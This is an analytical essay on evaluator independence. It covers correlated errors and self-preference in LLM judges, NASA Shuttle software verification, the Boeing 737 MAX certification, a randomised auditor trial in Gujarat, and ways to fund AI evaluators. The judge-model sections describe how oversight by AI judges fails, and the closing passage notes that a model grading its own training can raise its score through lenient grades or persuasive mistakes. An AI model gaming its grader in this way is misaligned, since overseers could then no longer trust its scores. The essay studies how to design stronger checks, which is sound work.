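The same problem arises when models judge other models' work. The following studies used fixed judges, and no model was being trained to get higher scores from them. Such training would create further problems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

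*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation, converts this into 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal only 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

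Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. A second judge of this kind would correct about 40 percent of the first one's errors, according to the formula at the start of this section.

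Small models whose weights anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier judges, the most capable ones. At that level, a small judge would correct about 55 percent of a frontier judge's errors, but the small judges were wrong on about a third of the items. In every 100 items, a small judge would rightly dispute about four of the frontier judge's verdicts and wrongly dispute about 30. A second frontier judge would rightly dispute about three and wrongly dispute about three. The small judge is only worth adding if someone can settle all those disputes with little effort.

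Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate the correlation between strong judges. When the key is wrong about an item, accurate judges will all disagree with it and appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels at random hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. Judges that err on only 8 percent of items are more sensitive to wrong labels, because a few of them make up a larger share of these judges' apparent errors. The figure of 0.56 may therefore be somewhat too high.

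*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, also compared judges within and across model families.

| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

At these correlations, if each judge erred on 10 percent of items, a second judge from the same family could correct 42 to 54 percent of the first judge's errors, and one from another family could correct 52 to 59 percent. Using a second judge from another developer therefore helps a little on average. The gap between same-family and other-family judges is widest in *SynthAVE*, perhaps because its judges seem to include the same model with different prompts.

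Averages also hide large differences between pairs. tianpan.co's *Judge Model Independence*, a guide for developers, recommends combining GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini because their failures should differ. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60, followed by GPT-4o and Claude at 0.59. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.77, when models from the same three developers forecast the answers to 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure is based on the sizes of forecasting errors, so it does not fit the formula for missed faults.

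### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have often found that judge models score their own outputs too highly. Shared errors could produce this result without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the key for grading other models, so a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

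In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested another explanation for self-preference, that judges are unsure on questions too hard for them. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge still preferred its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. A judge that favours its own work should prefer the bad answer more strongly when it wrote that answer.

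Over 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6 percent of the judges' apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. The average slightly overstates the correction because it includes reductions of more than 100 percent, from judges that disfavoured their own answers after the correction. Capping those reductions at 100 percent lowers the average to about 85 percent.

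Some real self-preference remained, particularly in larger models. On 50 general-knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer an average 62 percent chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Most of the models in the study are now old, so the remaining bias may be larger or smaller in current judges.

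These findings change the explanation for the errors more than they reduce the harm, because a confused judge that approves a wrong answer has still approved it. Even when the wrong answer came from another model, Qwen2.5-72B would have preferred it to a correct one about 43 percent of the time. A judge from another developer would fix most of the problem if favouritism were the main cause, but if the judge is guessing, a replacement helps only if it can answer the questions the first judge could not.

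### Choosing a second evaluator

How an evaluator reaches its verdicts can matter more than who employs it. If an outside organisation grades a developer's outputs with the same judge model the developer uses, the correlation between their errors will be close to 1 wherever the verdict comes from the model alone. The organisation's staff may choose better test questions, but those verdicts add little to the developer's own check. A judge model from another developer does better, but on the evidence above it will still repeat roughly half of the first judge's errors.

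A program that checks ground truth may add much more, for example by running code, recomputing a sum or checking each step of a formal proof. A wrong answer is no more likely to pass such a check because it is fluent or resembles what a language model would write. The program should therefore have a low correlation with a judge model, without the many false alarms of a small judge. None of these studies measured that correlation directly, so this is an inference from how the two kinds of checker work.

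The program can still share an error with the developer if whoever wrote its tests misunderstood the task in the same way. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write test data may make the same mistakes as programmers. The same could happen when one model writes both the code and its tests. A reference answer can also be questionable. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs counted as failures because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle and the reference program followed a different interpretation from theirs.

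Programs can't check the answers to many tasks, so evaluators will often have to share a judge model with the developer. For a judge model, the National Research Council's advice to test shared tools separately means using items whose answers people or programs have established without the judge's help, including items that the developer's model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and model against ground truth.

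The evaluator needs enough items for the judge to make a fair number of errors. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made about 65 errors. A judge that is wrong 8 percent of the time would need about 800 items to make as many.

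## Managerial independence and control over testing

Evaluators with their own staff, tools and test items can still miss a fault if someone else decides what they test. Managerial independence lets them decide what to test, how and when to test it, and how to report the results. Each of these four powers guards against a different way of weakening an evaluation.

### What the four powers protect against

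Evaluators who choose what to test can look in places that no developer feels responsible for. IBM wrote the Space Shuttle's primary flight software, and Rockwell wrote a backup. Neither company inspected more of the other's software than its written description. Intermetrics, the main outside contractor, examined how the two programs worked together. The National Research Council's interim report, *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), lists 37 formal error reports that the outside contractors had written or prompted in about four years. Twelve described errors that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Four of those arose from interactions between the primary and backup software, including one that could have shut down all the main engines.

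Control over its methods keeps an evaluator from being limited to reviewing paperwork. When the Shuttle Program Office planned to drop the outside contractors, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center proposed taking over some of their work. Its staff would have checked whether the developers followed their own procedures, but not the software itself. The National Research Council did not accept this as a substitute. According to the Council, IBM's inspection rules did not forbid mixing levels of arithmetic precision, so a check against those rules would have passed the Lambert routine that failed on Endeavour in 1992.

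Evaluators who set their own schedule can protect the slower parts of an evaluation. Intermetrics searched the primary software for mixed precision but lacked the time and money to do the same for the backup. The Council's definition, however, lets evaluators plan their own work only within the schedule of the whole system, so a launch date still limits them.

Free reporting lets evaluators tell people other than those who would have to fix a fault about it. Intermetrics found seven errors of the most severe class in the Shuttle's abort scenarios. It filed a formal error report on one, and the Shuttle program waived the other six, accepting them as known risks. The office responsible for keeping the Shuttle flying made that decision, and the contractors could not appeal to anyone above it. The decision may still have been right, because a severe error can be very unlikely to occur and any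 change to the code can introduce new errors.

NASA's current *SWE-141*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, puts evaluators under a separate chain of command and lets them set their own scope, methods and schedule. But it also has them negotiate their plan with the project they are checking. Some negotiation is unavoidable because evaluators need the project's documents and its engineers' time, but it gives a project that is running late some influence over how closely they examine it.

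### Who reported to whom on the Shuttle

Most decisions about the Shuttle's software went through the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, which belonged to the Shuttle Program Office and ranked every proposed change and error report. The table shows where each group of checkers fit in the organization, as the National Research Council described it in 1993.

| Group | Position | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
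| IBM's internal verification team | Reported to a different part of IBM from the developers | Shared the developers' employer, culture and commercial interests |
| Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology | Reported to the Shuttle program, at the same level as the developers | The control board decided which functions they could investigate |
| Johnson Space Center's safety office | Reported to the center's director | Had too few staff, and could not compel contractors to supply information |
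| NASA headquarters' safety office | Outside the program | Could only advise, and did not routinely receive reports of software problems |

Knowledge of the software was concentrated in the groups with the least freedom, so the groups with the most freedom knew too little to use that freedom. According to the Council's full 1993 study, the Johnson office had a vote on the control board, but NASA had assigned only one civil servant to software safety. The Council thought one person could attend meetings but do little else. People tracking software errors at headquarters did not have routine access to the databases the contractors used. Some NASA staff and contractors also believed that developers could withhold information by calling it proprietary. The Council did not fully investigate this, but it saw instances where this seemed to be happening.

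NASA's headquarters safety office defined verification as independent if the checking organisation was neither the developer nor the buyer of the software. This definition did not address who controlled the checking, so Intermetrics met it even though the buyer told it what to examine.

The Council's main example of the harm is the precision search that the program office cut short. But Intermetrics told the Council that it had done the search as a systems-engineering task, separate from its work as the independent evaluator. A rule protecting the scope of independent verification might therefore not have covered the search, unless the rule also let the evaluators take on such tasks themselves.

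The Council wanted NASA to move responsibility for independent verification out of the Shuttle program and to strengthen its safety offices. The headquarters office would gain the authority to approve or reject the program's oversight arrangements. The offices at the centers could demand any information they needed, and both they and headquarters would routinely see all reports of software problems. The Council also asked NASA to consider a safety certification panel separate from the program offices. It said many of its recommendations would cost nothing extra because they changed only who reported to whom and who had authority. It called the existing arrangement "valuable and effective" despite its limits.

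### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner's design is safe enough to carry passengers in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees, called authorized representatives, acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. Each engineer therefore had more than 60 representatives to oversee on average, in addition to certification work.

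The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

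The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the second crash, found that the FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers to review, then delegated them to Boeing. The panel also found that the FAA delegated approval of about 40 percent of the project's certification plans at the start and more as the work went on. By 2016 Boeing was responsible for 87 percent of the certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Unlike the Shuttle's evaluators, whose scope was restricted by the program office, the FAA itself gave up much of its control over the evaluation.

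Boeing's representatives knew important facts about MCAS that the FAA apparently did not. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan not to emphasize MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that emphasizing it would lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

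Other information arrived late or went to the wrong people. According to a government audit described in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing did not submit certification documents on changes that greatly increased MCAS's ability to lower the nose. FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News.

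Boeing's formal risk assessment of MCAS reached the FAA only a few months before the agency approved the aircraft in March 2017. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that FAA managers said manufacturers often submit these assessments near the end of the process. If so, the FAA has little control over timing for other aircraft either. By then the manufacturer has built and flown the design, so a regulator who objects is asking it to accept an expensive delay.

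### What investigators established and what critics inferred

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's system did not ensure that the representatives were adequately independent. These findings are consistent because the process allowed the gaps. The House committee acknowledges that the representatives broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent, and that Boeing did not have to share the simulator result.

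The representatives' reasons for keeping quiet are less certain. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey is good evidence of pressure at Boeing, but it does not connect that pressure to any decision about MCAS. The House committee also blames the representatives for interpreting the rules' requirements too narrowly, a mistake an employee can make without any pressure from a manager.

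The committee argues that FAA specialists would probably have recognized the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. This is a judgement made in hindsight, like the Council's view that Intermetrics might have found the Lambert error. Poor communication within the FAA also weakens the argument somewhat. The agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the news did not reach the certification engineers. If Boeing had disclosed more, that information might not have reached them either.

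Investigators also thought that regulators could delegate safely in some circumstances. With enough involvement from the FAA, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", the international panel wrote in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. The panel faulted the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS and being too little involved in the work to judge it independently. The House committee puts more weight on the representatives' conflict of interest and describes the FAA as a captured regulator. The panel's explanation accounts for most of the same facts with fewer assumptions about motive.

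In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval and before the crashes, unions representing FAA engineers and safety specialists objected to a planned reorganisation, so their warning was not based on hindsight. The plan would move engineers from checking designs in advance to auditing them afterwards, and the unions wrote that engineers would then be unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs. The FAA also did not reorganise until July 2017, after the MAX's approval, so the plan cannot have caused the failure to catch MCAS. However, the unions also said that the office overseeing Boeing was already devoting few resources to oversight, and the later investigations support that claim.

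Investigators studied the Shuttle and MAX cases because something had gone wrong. Nobody has compared similar projects that differed only in who controlled the testing. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' employees for years while airline safety improved, and by 1992 no software error had caused a Shuttle accident, so weak managerial independence can evidently coexist with good results for a long time. The two cases show how weak independence can let a fault through, but not how often that happens or how many accidents a stricter arrangement would prevent.

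### Distance, peer pressure and who hears first

Evaluators who are more distant from the developers usually produce findings more slowly. The Air Force told the Council this from experience but gave no measurements. It is plausible because outsiders may have to wait for documents that insiders helped to write, and they have more to learn. IBM estimated that even its own new employees needed at least two years to understand the Shuttle's flight software. Delaying a correction until the next phase of development may roughly double its cost, according to the Goddard laboratory's measurements.

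Aviation doesn't clearly show how much time independent evaluation adds either. After the crashes, the FAA judged for itself whether the MAX's design changes met its rules, rather than delegating those findings to Boeing, as HSToday reports. It completed the recertification in November 2020, 20 months after grounding the aircraft. But Boeing was redesigning MCAS during that time, and investigators kept finding other safety problems, so we can't tell how much of the 20 months was due to the FAA's closer involvement.

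Intermetrics avoided some of the delay by working closely with the developers. Its staff reviewed proposed changes, discussed problems with the programmers and took part in the control board's meetings. Developers and NASA staff told the Council that this contact had uncovered or prevented errors beyond those in the formal reports. The Air Force similarly believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team encouraged developers to work more carefully.

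The same closeness can make evaluators less candid. People who work together every day may hold back an objection to avoid conflict, protect their organisation or finish on time. The Council added that once a customer suggests a solution, everyone tends to think along the same lines. It found no instance of this on the Shuttle but considered the risk significant. The Council thought even Intermetrics's staff were close enough to the developers to feel some of this pressure.

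The evidence from Boeing is more direct, and the problem continued after the first reforms. American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight* reports that in a later FAA survey, 35 percent of respondents described an environment that did not support independence. The FAA had questioned only 32 of about 1,400 representatives, so this was roughly eleven people. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* reports that a review panel later heard similar fears of retaliation. Boeing had by then changed how it managed the representatives, but the panel thought the company could still punish them through their salaries or their priority in booking holidays.

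The Council's remedy was to have evaluators present their findings to developers and management at the same time. The developers then learn of a fault while it is still easy to fix, but they cannot delay or soften the report before management reads it. The rule also protects evaluators, because colleagues have little reason to call them disloyal for sending a report that everyone knows is required.

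At Boeing, by contrast, the international panel found that layers of internal procedure made it harder for representatives to contact the FAA directly, and that Boeing limited the contact it did allow to technical questions about how to show compliance. If the representative who raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation had been required to tell Boeing and the FAA together, the FAA would have heard them before it approved the aircraft, though it might still not have acted on them.

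Reporting to managers and developers at the same time has drawbacks. Managers receive findings that the developers could have explained away in a few minutes, and developers may come to see the evaluators as adversaries, as they did in the Goddard trial.

Reporting to management also helps little when management shares the developers' interests. Intermetrics reported to the same program office that was trying to control the Shuttle's costs. According to the House committee, FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. For such cases, the Air Force and Navy sometimes had their evaluators report to a group entirely outside the program. The Council suggested that NASA's headquarters safety office could have filled this role for the Shuttle. Such a group would be slow to deal with routine faults, but evaluators could take those straight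 to the developers and send the group only serious faults and disputes.

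## Financial independence and who pays

An evaluator that is fully free to choose its tests and report its findings may still depend on the company it evaluates for next year's income. In most markets for outside checks, the company under review chooses and pays the evaluator. It can then reward leniency without bribing anyone, by rehiring evaluators who go easy on it and dropping those who don't. Other evaluators will notice which kinds of reports get an evaluator rehired.

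A simple inequality describes the incentive. Suppose a client has failed a test. Hiding the failure is profitable for the evaluator when:

c + dV > qL

Here c is the money the evaluator saves by skipping some of the work, d is how much an honest report would lower its chance of future business, and V is the profit from that business. On the other side, q is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what the evaluator would then lose. If nobody rechecks reports, q is close to zero, and even a small V is enough to make a false report profitable.

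The inequality does not include who pays. A company that chooses its evaluator can punish an honest report by taking its business elsewhere, even if someone else pays, but a company with no say in the choice cannot, even if it must pay for the evaluation itself. Who sets the fee also matters, because an evaluator paid less than an honest check costs must either cut corners or lose money.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

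The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the trial described below normally hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

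Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which could withdraw it for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

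*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

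In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy, as measured by the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also made surprise rechecks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
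|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old rules, about 44 percent of the rechecked readings were over the limit, so auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations. Under the new rules, they hid about one in seven. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean.

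Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more violations at the plants they audited under the new rules than at those they audited under the old ones, so more honest firms joining the trial can't explain the improvement. When the researchers also adjusted for each plant's true pollution, the difference within firms was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant, but this comparison used far fewer readings.

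About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The standard deviation was large: for one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre, while the legal limit was 30. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

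The regulator's past penalties help explain this pattern, because the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

The evidence that plants became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that reports became more honest. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimated drop in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had a history of violations and other very high readings.

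### Why payment alone can't take the credit

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. In the inequality, random assignment brings d close to zero, because a plant can no longer choose a more lenient auditor. Rechecks raise q. A higher fee covers the cost of the work and increases L, because auditors have more to lose if the regulator disqualifies them. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have kept picking lenient ones even if a central pool paid the fees.

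Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that checking auditors' accuracy mattered a great deal. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed at that point. They also found that auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

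The trial also did not test a pool financed by the audited companies, because the researchers raised the money themselves. If companies can't withhold their contributions or choose their auditors, the source of the money should make little difference, but that conclusion rests on the inequality rather than the trial. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude.

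### Credit ratings before 2008

The most familiar warning about letting clients pay their evaluators comes from finance. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, including those backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this arrangement inflated the ratings, though they do not test this explanation. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

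Duflo and colleagues cite two supporting studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team responsible for internal monitoring of securities judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

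Payment by issuers may not have been the main cause of the crisis-era failures. A bundle of mortgages is dangerous if many borrowers default together, and an agency could underestimate that risk no matter who paid it. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, long before the mortgage boom, so payment alone does not explain why ratings failed when they did. But Griffin and Tang's result makes ignorance a less convincing explanation, because part of the same agency was making better judgements. Strobl and Xia's result suggests that payment did bias ratings, but it concerns companies rather than mortgage securities.

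Defenders of the arrangement can also point to reputation, since agencies sell trust and a few large ones have more to lose from a scandal than dozens of small auditors do. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give evaluators better incentives, but they think recent American history shows that this is not enough without regulation. On balance, payment by issuers probably did make ratings more generous, but nobody has an equivalent of the Gujarat rechecks to show by how much.

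American reforms mostly left the choice of evaluator with the client. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, which makes it harder for them to withhold the fee over a grade they dislike. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, put company auditors under a new oversight board, but companies continued to hire them directly. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

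### Who could pay for AI evaluation

AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

The simplest safeguards restrict the contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar both payment that depends on the findings and any other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Other business can matter more to an evaluator than the evaluation fee. Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts.

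In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) agree that payment should not depend on results, but think this rule is not enough because an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. They note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with equally large clients would need at least ten to stay within the 10 percent limit, or seven for the 15 percent limit. Because so few companies build the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit unless evaluators also take other work.

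They listed several other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. In January 2026 they recommended none of these because there was too little evidence, but they urged progress towards an alternative by the end of the year. Insurers are an attractive option because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, an insurer has little financial reason to investigate harm that its policies don't cover, and AI's largest potential harms may be too widespread to insure easily.

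Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a voluntary fund. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. They compare this to the average audit fee of a large American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. After a set period with one company, an evaluator would have to move to another.

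In Gujarat, limiting auditors to three years with the same plant did not prevent widespread false reporting, because each plant could choose its next auditor. Rotation is more promising in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, where the fund would make that choice.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies pay for evaluations. An oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan of the tests and evidence they needed. The administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids, which should prevent the price competition that made honest audits unprofitable in Gujarat. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay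 evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The table compares these plans with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant and auditor, by bargaining |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers | The researchers, at random | The researchers |
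| Koivula and Tlaie | AI companies, voluntarily | The fund | Not specified |
| Kalkar and colleagues | AI companies, by law | The fund's administrator | Competing bids, which the administrator compares |

Kalkar and colleagues cite precedents for making companies fund oversight. Public companies in the United States must finance the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards government review of their products since 1992. These precedents offer less support for assigning private evaluators to companies, because American companies still hire their own auditors and government staff review the drugs. Britain's financial regulator comes closer, because it can appoint an outside expert to examine a firm at the firm's expense, though it sometimes lets the firm make the appointment.

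Lawmakers have so far done more to require evaluations than to change who pays for them. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. The auditors must be "financially independent" of the companies, but a pooled fund is only one way a state might try to meet that standard.

### Capture, cost and scarce expertise

A central fund gives companies a single institution to pressure. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance, having a public body approve its budget, and requiring members of the committee that assigns evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. The fund's administrator would not see the evaluators' findings, so it could not easily reward favourable ones. These protections are sensible, but the administrator would still operate under the body that decides who is qualified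 to evaluate AI. Anyone who gained control of that body might influence both who qualifies and who gets the work.

The voluntary fund is more exposed because a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A trust would solve only part of this problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

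Donations don't avoid the problem either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links from investors in AI companies to charities, and from those charities to evaluators, with staff moving among all three. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38 percent of its 2025 revenue, for instance, came from the personal holdings of OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Bak-Coleman documents relationships but does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. But the argument is partly about whether outsiders can reasonably trust the arrangement, and the relationships affect that even if every report is honest.

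A compulsory levy would reduce evaluators' reliance on such donors, but companies could still offer other rewards. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to future jobs and future access to models. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and evaluators. They also worry that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access. A fund would therefore have to control access as well as money. Kalkar and colleagues would give an outside arbitrator the final decision when a company refuses to provide information.

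The cost seems manageable for the largest companies. In Gujarat, the new fee was almost twice what plants had been paying. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The voluntary AI fund would cost a company one dollar for every $2,000 of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A small developer might find any serious evaluation expensive, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale of fees.

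The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. The Gujarat researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified to do the same standard measurements. AI evaluators specialise in areas such as deception or biological risk, so assigning them entirely at random would often send the wrong experts. If only one organisation can do a particular evaluation, the fund cannot choose between evaluators.

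Kalkar and colleagues propose first matching evaluators to the task, then either rotating the work among those who qualify or having them compete for it. Evaluators could form teams, and part of the fund would pay to train new ones. Assignments may also need to be fairly long. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

The shortage also makes rechecks harder to organise. In Gujarat, engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the trial did the rechecks, using the same standard methods as the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving money for replications that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model can break into a practice computer network, but it would have much more trouble rechecking a judgement about whether a company takes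 safety seriously. The fund could not fairly pay evaluators for accuracy where nobody can measure it.

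## What happens when a model grades its own training

When a model grades its own training, a generous grade or a persuasive mistake can raise its score as easily as a better answer can. The effect is more direct than for an auditor who depends on a client for next year's fees, who has a reason to be lenient but can still refuse. How often self-grading inflates scores depends on how much the evaluator and the model have in common, and on whether anything else ever checks the answers.

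### Degrees of merging

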